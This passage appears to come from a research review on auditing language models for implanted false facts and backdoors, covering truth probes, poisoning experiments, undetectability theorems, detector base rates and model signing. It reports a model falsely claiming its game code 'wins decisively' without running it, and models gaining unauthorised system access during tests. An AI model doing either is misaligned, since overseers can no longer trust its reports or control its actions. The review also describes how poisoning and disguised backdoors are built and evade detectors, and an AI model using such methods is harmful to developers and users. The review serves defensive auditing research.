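An ordinary truth probe is more likely to detect an implanted fact when training changes what a model says more than what it represents. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) show how much this depends on how the fact is implanted. They took 12 recent events for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome, and trained it on the same false outcome for each event using two datasets. One was generated from instructions to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other was generated from a description of a world in which the outcome had happened and the consequences that followed. They removed the instructions and descriptions before training.

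All the resulting models stated the false outcome when asked. To look behind the answers, the researchers took the truth probe's average score for true statements about the event, subtracted its average for the implanted ones, and divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unrelated prompts. With averages of 2 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the margin would be 3, and the truth would still be well ahead. After training on the coherent story, the margin was below zero for most events, so the probe ranked the false outcome above the true one. After training on the bare assertions, the true outcome generally kept more of its lead. (The researchers' main interest was in a side effect: the more of this lead survived, the more harmful the model's answers to unrelated questions became.)

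Slocum and colleagues had found something similar by studying models' behaviour. Starting every training document with a notice that its contents were false hardly weakened the implants, except for egregious claims. When they trained models on chats that included an instruction to pretend the claim was true, no implant remained once they removed the instruction.

Training a model to role-play can also make it assert and defend outdated claims while barely changing how a truth probe scores them. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures, so that a model playing Darwin would say that light travels through the ether. The models took on the identity in 98% of answers. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the probe's score for the outdated claims rose by only 0.05. A more thorough method of character training raised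 it by 0.12, and those models defended the claims against a challenge 62% of the time.

A large gap between a model's answers and its truth probe's results is worth investigating in an audit. It may indicate a shallow implant, such as a claim taught by repetition without a supporting story. Harmless role-play can also cause a gap, and a well-made implant may not produce one.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

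Slocum and colleagues' prompted models abandoned the facts in their prompts under pressure, but they had not been specially trained in how to treat a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, from November 2026, trains a single model to accept any fact placed in a special tag. Each training document follows a tag containing the fact it supports, which is usually false. On simple questions about facts left out of training, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the tagged fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

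The effect is shallower than with ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. After two rounds of pushback, the model still held the false fact in 47% of conversations, and models trained on one particular fact did better. Claims about events after the cutoff were a weak point, because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt. These claims had been the hardest to detect with documents alone.

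The study reads falsity from activations with a Jacobian lens rather than a truth probe. The lens uses a linear map to estimate how an activation in a middle layer will affect the last layer, and translates the result into words. The researchers counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. They applied the lens at the end of the tag, just after the model had processed the fact.

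| Model | Fact in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on one false fact | The fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | False facts implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |

A model trained on a single false fact still flags other false claims, but an auditor who ran a list of claims through it would get no warning about the implanted one.

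Part of the drop in the trained models occurs because training them to accept tagged facts weakened the signal for falsehoods in general. When the researchers also put plainly false statements in the system prompt without a tag, the reading was 1.74 in the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained models. Fitting a new lens to each trained model made no difference.

The falsity count also did not predict which facts the model would defend. Across 80 facts, its correlation with holding out under push-back was 0.03. The correlation became −0.37, in the expected direction, only after a further stage of training that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning where it came from. The researchers acknowledge that this stage optimises the behaviour they use to measure belief, and that the model might learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than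 before.

Models trained on a false fact also became more likely to treat other invented things as real, a side effect that could be useful to an auditor. When asked in the study whether various things were real or fictional, the original model gave invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite, an average probability of 0.8% of being real. In models trained on one false fact each, the average was 34%, though none of the training was about orrenite. Their confidence in real things hardly changed, and they still recognised famous fictions such as Hogwarts. Presumably, training on thousands of documents full of invented experts and institutes had made unfamiliar names seem more credible.

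An auditor could run this check using only next-token probabilities, without suspecting any particular claim. It would indicate what kind of training the model had, but not which fact was implanted. The experiment also did not include a model trained on synthetic documents about true facts, and such documents may contain just as many invented names. The model trained to accept tagged facts showed a smaller change, to 12%.

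### Whether anyone can say what a model believes

Much of this evidence is described in terms of what a model "believes", as if researchers had a known answer to check a probe against. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that they often don't. Testing a deception detector requires cases in which a model says one thing and believes another, so researchers must first establish what it believes.

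Smith and colleagues had hoped to implant a belief with synthetic documents and then take it as given. But researchers can find out whether the implant worked only by using the tests they would use for any other belief. Smith and colleagues cite Slocum and colleagues' work as an excellent example of such testing, and as evidence that whether an implant works varies from claim to claim.

Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. This works less well for language models than for people or animals, because a small change in the prompt can change the prediction. When they told Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. When they cast it as an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House, it almost always dropped the role as soon as they said it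 could stop. The Llama model that calculates with an inverse cube law and then marks the law as an error is a similar case. Smith and colleagues allow that several accounts of a system's beliefs may predict its behaviour equally well, with no further fact about which is correct.

Auditors who each use only one test for implanted facts could reach opposite conclusions, depending on the test. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions in four fields, including mathematics and cooking. Afterwards the model gave wrong answers in its own words, but on multiple-choice questions it still assigned higher probabilities to the right ones. With a truth probe, the kind of wrong answer used in training became harder to tell from the truth as the training answers became more wrong.

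Sturgeon and colleagues add that a truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. The probe's training labels can't rule this out, because they record what is true in the world. It is safe to assume that the model's belief matches the label for a fact like the capital of France, but the probe is meant to test whether they match for an implanted claim.

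The objection weakens claims about belief more than it weakens the search for implants. Researchers who implant 20 facts for an experiment know which 20 they are, so they can measure how many a detector finds and how many untouched facts it flags, without deciding what the model believes. They can judge the strict probe this way. An ordinary truth probe, even a perfect one, finds an implant only when the model asserts a claim that it still represents as false.

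## Whether an implant can be undetectable in principle

Every detector described so far misses some implants. Attackers can suppress the separation that spectral methods rely on, and researchers have built backdoors that evade each family of methods for comparing two models. Improved or new methods might catch these implants, but cryptographers have asked whether an implant could escape every possible detector.

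### Undetectable to whom

As with the practical methods, the answer depends on the auditor's access and whether there is a reference model. It also depends on computing power, because a test that would take a trillion years is no use to a real auditor. Some proofs rule out even tests that slow.

Goldwasser and colleagues gave the standard definition in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). They compare an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor. The auditor receives a model from one of the two, without knowing which, and runs a test $A$ that either flags the model or doesn't. The test's advantage is

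$$\left|\Pr[A \text{ flags a tampered model}] - \Pr[A \text{ flags an honest model}]\right|$$

The advantage of a useful test is its detection rate minus its false alarm rate. A test that flags 72% of tampered models and 18% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.54, and a coin toss has an advantage of 0. The backdoor is undetectable if every test available to the auditor has a negligible advantage. Here, "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other power of $1/n$ as a security parameter $n$ (roughly, the length of the attacker's secret key) grows.

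If this holds for every test that runs in a reasonable time, the two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable. They may still differ, but finding the difference would take too long. Similarly, an encrypted message looks like random characters to anyone without the key, although someone with unlimited time could try every key until one produced readable text. With a 128-bit key, that could take about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ attempts.

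The definition doesn't give the auditor a reference model from the same training run. An auditor who knows the honest procedure can train new models with it, but training involves random choices, so the new models' weights will differ from the suspect model's even if the suspect has no implant.

### What the theorems prove

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

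Their result for auditors who can only send queries applies to any classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Without the key, no efficient auditor can find a single input on which the tampered and original models give different answers, even by querying both, so a reference model doesn't help. An auditor who can read the weights might still notice the backdoor, because this construction is not designed to hide it there.

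They also proved that, for certain learners built on random features, tampering can be undetectable even to auditors who have all the weights and the training data. These learners draw their first layer at random, leave it unchanged, and train only the layer after it. The company uses the honest procedure and the honest data, and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of network, telling these numbers from genuinely random ones would be as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which the theorem assumes are infeasible. Auditors also have no clean earlier version to compare with, since the tampering comes before any training.

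Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this lattice-based backdoor gives the company no real advantage, because anyone can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better. Their own result covers deep networks whose first layer is random and frozen and whose later layers meet a smoothness condition. It holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power, because the honest and tampered models follow almost the same distribution. If the total variation distance between the two distributions were 0.02, an auditor facing an equal mix of honest and tampered models would guess right at most 51% of the time.

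The backdoor is a pair of very different inputs to which the model gives nearly the same output. Models trained honestly also contain such pairs, but finding one is infeasible. The tampering therefore leaves the model almost unchanged, and only the trainer knows where a pair is. An implanted fact can't work like this, because it has to change the model's answers.

### Hidden behaviour and hidden origin

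A backdoor hides a behaviour, so the bank never sees the model approve a bad loan unless someone with the key has altered the application. Users can usually see an implanted fact in the model's answers, but they can't see that somebody planted it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, poisoning made the models more likely to answer that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, whoever asked.

An auditor may still not know which question to ask, but this is a much smaller obstacle than not knowing a secret key. At 100 questions a second, an auditor could ask a model 10 million questions in about 28 hours. Checking the answers would take more work, but far less than the $10^{38}$ attempts that guessing a key could take.

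Some implants fall between the two types. If a model gives the false length of the Yangtze only when a code word appears in the prompt, it has a backdoor, and the theorems are relevant. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) also trained models to write negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up. The person's name acts as the trigger, so anyone who asks about that person can see the behaviour.

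The origin of a claim can be hidden completely without cryptography. Suppose a Facebook user posted the story of the 183 arrested arsonists because they believed it. Suppose instead that someone else wrote the same post so that language models would learn the claim. A developer would collect the same training set in either case and, with the same random numbers, train a model with the same weights. Every test would give the same result on the two models, so its advantage would be zero even for an auditor with the weights, the training data and unlimited computing power. The auditor could still discover that the claim is false, but only outside evidence, such as the poster's private messages, could show that it was an implant.

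### From the theorems to implanted facts

It is tempting to conclude from these theorems that auditors can't detect implanted facts at all. Spelled out, the argument would go like this.

1. Some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor with full access.
2. The proof covers large language models.
3. An implanted fact is a backdoor of this kind.
4. The person implanting it has as much control over training as the proof requires.
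5. Therefore, no auditor can detect an implanted fact.

Step 1 is true under the stated assumptions, but it shows only that undetectable backdoors exist. The backdoors that researchers normally study are easier to find. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights and gave the auditor the weights and the type of behaviour to look for, but no training data or reference model. One method tried about 24,000 tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, although the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, which a real auditor couldn't do. Three methods that searched for the trigger by optimisation never found it, and no method reliably exposed every backdoor.

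The theorems that assume the auditor has full access don't cover ordinary language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why Goldwasser and colleagues' proof doesn't extend to them. "Looks honest" has a precise meaning when an honest model's weights are drawn from a known random distribution, but a pre-trained model's weights have no such known distribution. This makes undetectability harder to prove, and it also leaves the auditor without a clear standard for what an honest model looks like.

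*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the proofs to language models, using a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the honest models in that proof must also contain scrambled programs, and that the technique is far from practical. They also mention a 2026 result for pre-trained image classifiers, which brings the proofs closer to models used in practice.

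| Result | Models covered | Auditor's access | Auditor's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | All classifiers | Queries | Limited |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Limited |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Scrambled networks and language models | Weights | Limited |
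| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Weights | Unlimited |

Step 3 is the weakest. The proofs for classifiers depend on a secret that the auditor can't guess, and a fact that appears openly in the model's answers involves no such secret. If a model gives 450°F as the oven temperature for cakes and its earlier version gave 350°F, one question is enough to show the difference. The query theorem rules out telling a backdoored model from its original version this way.

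An attacker's control over training depends on how they implant the fact. In Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs, the attacker trains the model or alters it afterwards. Someone who fine-tunes a model on synthetic documents and publishes it has that much control, but someone who plants text on the web can't choose the developer's random numbers or add anything to the finished network. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that spectral methods could usually detect poisoned data. That now looks too optimistic as a general rule, but it shows that they didn't intend their theorems to cover poisoned data.

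These results therefore don't rule out a reliable detector for openly stated false claims, but they don't guarantee one either. A fact that appears only after a secret trigger could be much harder to find.

### Twin models

An implant can completely avoid one trace, lateness. Imagine two models with the same design and the same training set of 100 million documents, 10,000 of which say that cakes bake at 450°F. The scattered twin is trained on those 10,000 documents at random points throughout pre-training, and the late twin is trained on them all at the end. Suppose both end up recommending 450°F.

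An auditor of the late twin can use any version saved before the last 10,000 documents as a clean reference model. A recency probe might also help a little, although it works poorly on familiar subjects like cakes.

The scattered twin learned about 450°F the same way it learned genuine facts. On average, half of the planted documents came in the first half of training, and the last one came about 10,000 documents before the end. Any genuine fact that appears in 10,000 randomly placed documents has the same pattern, so a probe that measures only timing can't separate planted facts from genuine ones, however accurate it is. Copies saved earlier in training don't help much, since one saved 1% of the way through would already have been trained on about 100 of the planted documents.

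Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could require proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure. The scattered twin would pass this check, because the developer did run the agreed procedure on the agreed data, which contained the lie.

### Conflict and missing corroboration

The scattered twin may still contain other traces, because the model learned the false claim alongside everything else in its training data. If the training set also has 5,000 documents that give 350°F and nothing distinguishes the two groups, the model should give 450°F a probability of about two thirds and 350°F about one third. An auditor could look for questions where the probability is split like this, but it would also be split on the many questions where bakers disagree in good faith.

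Tian and Rizoiu found this kind of trace even where a model still answered correctly. After training on 500 false statements per country, their smallest model still preferred some of the true capitals, but by an average of only 0.15 in log probability per token, compared with 18.4 in models trained on true statements. An auditor without such models could compare the suspect capital's lead with those of other capitals in the same model, but this would produce more false alarms.

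Related facts can also conflict. The planted temperature of 450°F is about 232°C, but European recipes say 180°C. Unless the planted documents also cover Celsius, the scattered twin might give an American one temperature and a German another. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire study, models trained on the misleading posts said in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only 7 of the 15 gave the posts' figure of 183, and others gave 133, 13 or 18. Such inconsistency is a reason to check a claim but weak evidence of an implant, since models trained on neutral text often gave 133 too.

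A false fact may leave a trace even after someone corrects it. Tian and Rizoiu retrained poisoned models on the true capitals until they preferred the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the guessing game that depends on those answers, the corrected models picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance, while clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%. However, these results come from three runs of one model in which the false statements had replaced the true ones. When the false statements appeared alongside true ones, as they do in the scattered twin, the corrected models scored 82.7% and showed no consistent difference from clean ones.

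Genuine facts also tend to have independent support. Cookbooks, oven manuals and packets of cake mix all give temperatures near 350°F, in many languages. A planted claim has only the support its author supplied, so an auditor could ask the model where the claim comes from and what follows from it. The author can easily generate supporting documents with a language model, but may reveal the implant by repeatedly citing the same invented expert.

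Both traces are weakest for obscure claims. A museum's founding date may appear only on the museum's own website, and a private person's address conflicts with nothing else in the training data. Well-known facts ought to be harder to overturn because more true documents contradict the false claim. Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for common, concrete facts than for specialised ones, but they controlled the ratio of true to false statements. On the real web, a common fact would have far more true statements supporting it.

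They also found that the models' preferences stayed stable for long periods, then switched abruptly to the false answer. A finished model may therefore show little sign of the earlier competition.

### How much poison, and how long it lasts

Outsiders could produce something like the scattered twin only if a small amount of planted text has an effect that survives the rest of training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, though 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model. For false claims, the best evidence that a very small amount can have an effect comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation, or adding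 that much, raised harmful answers by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

How long the effect lasts varies widely. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they didn't test whether one would survive realistic post-training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, false beliefs and two kinds of backdoor survived post-training, but a backdoor meant to stop the model from refusing requests did not.

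Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, report much stronger persistence. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data so that a model acting as an agent would run a harmful command after a trigger. In their most effective version, the backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training almost undiminished. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest. General benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%.

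Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for planted claims, with post-training removing more of the effect in larger models. Both results could be right. Clean post-training data rarely include the trigger, so they don't directly correct the backdoor, whereas other things the model learns are more likely to affect an openly stated claim. The two teams also measured very different things.

Further training on text that leaves out the lie doesn't necessarily remove it. Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models for another 2,048 steps on text that didn't mention the affected countries, and the number of prompts answered with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals suppressed the false answers. In the bushfire study, the number of replies giving the exact figure fell from 22 of 48 to 3 as training continued. But the replies still tended to be far too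 high, and a decision based on them was wrong slightly more often than before.

The medical study's defence checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships, so it doesn't depend on when or how the model learned a claim. The review reports that this caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and that 81.3% of its flags were correct. The same check would work equally well on either twin if the database included the right baking temperature.

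## From a trace to an audit finding

Suppose an auditor wants to report, based on a detector's flag, that someone implanted the claim about cakes in a copy of Llama. Whether the flag supports that finding depends on five premises.

1. Implanting a fact changes a model's activations measurably.
2. The change differs from the changes that legitimate updates cause.
3. An auditor can calibrate a detector without knowing the implants.
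4. The detector's false alarm rate is tolerable when implants are rare.
5. The detector still works against someone who expects it.

The first premise has the most support, since a model can't change an answer without some change in its activations, and detectors of ROME edits have reached an F1 of 98%. But measuring the change usually requires a baseline, such as the old weights or a set of facts known to be unedited, and an auditor may have neither. Even when trained on labelled facts, Slocum and colleagues' strict probe missed the most plausible implanted false facts.

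### Legitimate changes and false positives

The second premise is harder to defend, because developers have many ordinary reasons to teach a model something late. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives their knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so the models learned whatever they know about that month in the three months before the card appeared. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its catalogue teaches it hundreds of new product names, and a recency probe detects new names best. A developer who uses MEND to correct a model's belief about Lionel Messi's club makes the same kind of weight change as an attacker who falsifies it. Synthetic documents aren't a sign of sabotage either, as Anthropic's work on model specifications shows.

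The best evidence for the premise is that the strict probe separated most false implants from true ones. But this result doesn't show that the probe can tell whether an implant is malicious, so a developer's honest mistake in an update would look like an attack.

A fault can also look planted when nobody planted it. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model picks up from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit one in the same way as a planted trigger.

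Model comparison has its own false positives, and researchers use the term in different ways. Kassem and colleagues count a false positive when a method fails to find any feature that controls the fine-tuned behaviour, which an auditor would call a miss. By this definition, *Delta-Crosscoder* had a false positive rate of 0% on ten test models, compared with 40 to 60% for three older methods. In most of the ten models, only the top-ranked feature consistently affected the behaviour. The other candidates don't count as false positives by this definition, but an auditor would still have to investigate them.

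Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, which can make an existing feature look new. Current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from one that fine-tuning introduced, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses.

Other findings are correct but irrelevant. Kempf and colleagues compared a model with a version fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. Both of their methods correctly identified that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, but these changes were only side effects of the training. Neither method found the assumption, because it never appeared in the answers they compared.

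Control models help with some of these problems. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the idea for their control models from TrojAI, which includes clean models trained on data containing the trigger with the correct labels.

### Calibrating on other examples

An auditor needs examples of implants to choose a detector's cut-off, but the implants in the suspect model are what the audit is supposed to find. One solution is to use examples that don't involve the implant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues did this with a sleeper agent, a model that behaves well until a trigger appears. They computed a direction from exchanges in which an assistant answered yes or no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. That direction separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, with an AUROC above 99%, even though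 the exchanges contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

This strongly supports the third premise for backdoors but doesn't help much with facts. The probe detects misbehaviour only on prompts that trigger it, and it probably works because the model represents what it is doing as dangerous. There is no reason to expect a model that learned about 450°F from a coherent set of documents to represent its baking advice that way.

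To find implanted facts, an auditor would have to train a detector on facts implanted for practice, and it might not work on facts that someone else implanted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about auditing games, in which researchers fine-tune a model to hide a behaviour and measure how much a tool helps an investigator find it. The results can vary a lot with how the researchers trained the model, and it isn't clear that tools that help in these games would also help find behaviour that arose naturally.

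TrojAI had this difficulty on a larger scale. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models and took significant work to adapt. Searching the weights for statistical anomalies worked best on small models with an available reference set, and much less well on large models.

### A hundred implants among a million facts

The fourth premise fails for most detectors, even well-calibrated ones. Suppose a model knows 1,000,000 facts, 100 of them implanted. (The real proportion is unknown but probably small.) A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate finds 90 of the implants, but it also flags 99,990 of the 999,900 untouched facts, so fewer than one in a thousand of its flags are correct.

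Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% leaves 9,999 false alarms, and about 0.9% of the flags are then right. On a balanced test set, the same two detectors would have a precision of 90% and 99%. The difference comes entirely from the share of facts that are implants:

$$\frac{\text{right flags}}{\text{wrong flags}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false alarm rate}} \times \frac{\text{implants}}{\text{untouched facts}}$$

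The first fraction describes the detector and is 9 or 90 here. The second fraction is 1 on a balanced test set and about 1/10,000 in the model.

| Facts tested | Implants | False alarm rate | True hits | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 in the model | 100 | 10% | 90 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1,000,000 in the model | 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 200 in a balanced test set | 100 | 10% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
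| 200 in a balanced test set | 100 | 1% | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| 200 on a list of suspects | 20 | 10% | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 200 on a list of suspects | 20 | 1% | 18 | about 2 | 91% |

The best detector of ROME edits has the same problem. If its F1 of 98% means that recall and precision are both 98%, its false alarm rate is 2%. In the model with a million facts, it would find 98 implants and raise about 20,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 200 would be a real implant.

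A detector with 90% recall would need a false alarm rate of about 0.009% for half of its flags to be right. An auditor could be 95% confident that the rate was that low only if the detector flagged none of about 33,000 untouched facts. Slocum and colleagues' strict test had 40 true facts, 20 of them implanted. Even a perfect score on 40 facts is compatible with a false alarm rate of 7%.

Testing only a list of suspected claims improves the odds that a flag is correct far more than a tenfold cut in false alarms does. Suppose the auditor has the original version of the model, uses contrastive decoding to recover what the fine-tuning taught, and writes down 200 claims, 20 of which are implants. Half of the first detector's flags would then be correct, but it would miss the other 80 implants because they aren't on the list. The false alarm rate may also be much higher on this list than on ordinary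 facts. The model learned all 200 claims in the same fine-tuning, so a detector that responds to how late a claim was learned would flag nearly all of them.

The same arithmetic applies to whole models. If 3 of the 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B contained planted facts, an auditor whose detector caught all three and flagged 1% of the rest would wrongly suspect about 30 publishers.

Many false alarms are tolerable if a second check takes little effort. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during tests. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew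 about and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out the set of transcripts containing it.

The second check is less obvious for implanted facts. A person who spent five minutes on each of the first detector's 100,080 flags would need about four years of full-time work. A language model could do it much faster, but it could only check whether each claim is true, because a reviewer can't look up whether somebody planted it.

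### An implant whose author expects the audit

Most of the results so far come from implants that nobody tried to hide. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained versions of their backdoors to leave no trace on ordinary text. One backdoor makes the model bring up whales after a trigger string. Diff Mining ranked a whale word first for the original version, but no higher than 8,582nd for the disguised one. The best weight comparison still ranked a whale word first for the disguised version. Other changes to the model hid backdoors from the weight comparison but not from Diff Mining or the Activation Difference Lens.

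This gives the fifth premise some support, since an attacker has to defeat every method the auditor might use. But an auditor who follows up every flag from any method also gets the false alarms from all of them. Following up only the flags that all the methods agree on reduces false alarms, but then an attacker can avoid follow-up by defeating just one method.

An attacker may not need a disguise, since mixing ordinary web text into the training data or choosing a plausible claim can defeat some detection methods.

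### The traces side by side

The traces differ in what an auditor needs in order to read them, and each is evidence on a different question.

| Trace | Access needed | Question it bears on | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signature | Training set and model | Which training examples are poisoned? | All planted pictures removed in four of eight trials | F1 of at most 0.34 on insecure code without a trigger |
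| Unusual confidence | Activations or next-token probabilities | Did someone edit this fact? | F1 of 98% on ROME edits to GPT-J | Editing methods missing from the detector's training |
| Edited matrix | Weights | What is the new answer? | 91 to 99% recovered for ROME | Under 3% recovered for AlphaEdit |
| Acquisition-time signature | Activations, and names with known training stages | Did the model learn this late? | Over 90% accuracy on invented names | About 60% when the name appeared in both stages |
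| Difference from a reference model | Both models' activations, weights or probabilities | What was the later training about? | Exact names and numbers from the documents | Similar traces from harmless fine-tuning |
| Position on a truth probe | Activations, and labelled true and false statements | Does the model represent this claim as false? | Most false implants caught by the strict probe | The most plausible implants |

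To conclude that someone implanted a false claim on purpose, the auditor has to combine a trace with evidence from outside the model, such as a record of who trained it or a reliable source on the claim.

### Signatures, records and fact-checking

Some of that outside evidence is better than any trace for answering particular questions, such as whether anyone has changed a model since its developer released it. The developer can compute a hash of each file, a short string of characters that will almost certainly be different if anyone alters even one weight. OpenSSF, an industry group for the security of open-source software, has a format for listing the hash of every file in a model and putting one digital signature on the list. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced software for signing and checking models of any size. NVIDIA describes signing each version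 of a model in this format.

Checking the hashes of a signed model will reveal a ROME edit with practically no false alarms, even if the auditor doesn't know the editing method or suspect any particular fact. One reason Google (2025) gives for signing models is that a model is an "uninspectable collection of weights".

The signature check has two large gaps. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages will sign the poisoned model. Every legitimately fine-tuned copy fails a check against the original's signature, so a mismatch shows only that the files are different. Google (2023) acknowledged that a signature can't establish everything about a model and recommended also using SLSA, a specification for signed records of how software was produced and what went into it.

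For a language model, such a record could identify the training data. An auditor who also had the data could search it for documents from any stage of training that recommend 450°F. But *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the signing-tool project Sigstore, describes trusted records of the training process as a future step. Outsiders rarely get the data either. Anthropic's *System Card* describes the training data for Mythos 5.1 in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

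The auditor can also check whether the claims are true, as the medical study did with its database. It matters little to someone baking a cake whether a wrong temperature was planted deliberately or is an ordinary error.

An audit cannot treat every false claim as an implant, because models make many ordinary errors. Suppose 5% of the untouched facts in the million are wrong and all 100 implants are false. A perfect fact-checker would find about 50,100 false claims, of which 0.2% are implants. If it checked only the claims that the first detector flagged, it would find about 5,090 false ones, of which 90, or 1.8%, are implants. The detector makes the list of false claims much shorter, but nearly everything on it is still an ordinary mistake. Fact-checking also misses implants that are true, such as the home address, and claims that have no reliable source to check against.

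A false answer may come from the system prompt rather than the weights. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes asserted conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, when a system prompt steered it to. The model recognised in its written reasoning that the claims were false. An auditor should therefore test a model without the instructions that a company has added to it.

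### Published audits

Anthropic already uses activations in audits of its own models. For the September 2026 *System Card*, it used a natural language autoencoder, a system that describes the activation at a single token in words. An investigator based on Claude read transcripts alongside these descriptions and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning.

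In one session, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had no way to run code. The descriptions at those words indicated that the model "never actually ran it in the session" and was making up the results. In a long simulated conversation with a user who had come to depend on it, the model behaved well, but the descriptions suggested that it was treating the conversation as a graded exercise. Anthropic lists ten such patterns and considers none of them a sign of significant misalignment. Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 reports that interpretability analyses showed that model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

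All ten patterns describe what the model is doing in a conversation, not where its beliefs came from. Starting from flagged transcripts gives an auditor a shortlist to investigate, which makes sense for finding hidden intentions. But this kind of search could easily miss an implanted fact, because a model that confidently recommends 450°F may produce an unremarkable transcript.

The closest published work to a search for implanted content is Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), which compares open models from different companies. It uses a crosscoder with separate sections for features that two models share and features that only one has. A comparison can flag thousands of features, and only a small fraction may matter. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it let the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre,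 and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it led the model to assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

The first feature appeared in all five runs of the method and the second in four of five, so these are fairly reliable findings about the models. But Anthropic states that the method doesn't determine whether a feature came from a deliberate decision in training or was an unintended result of the data. As of March 2026, the researchers had not applied the method to the most capable models.

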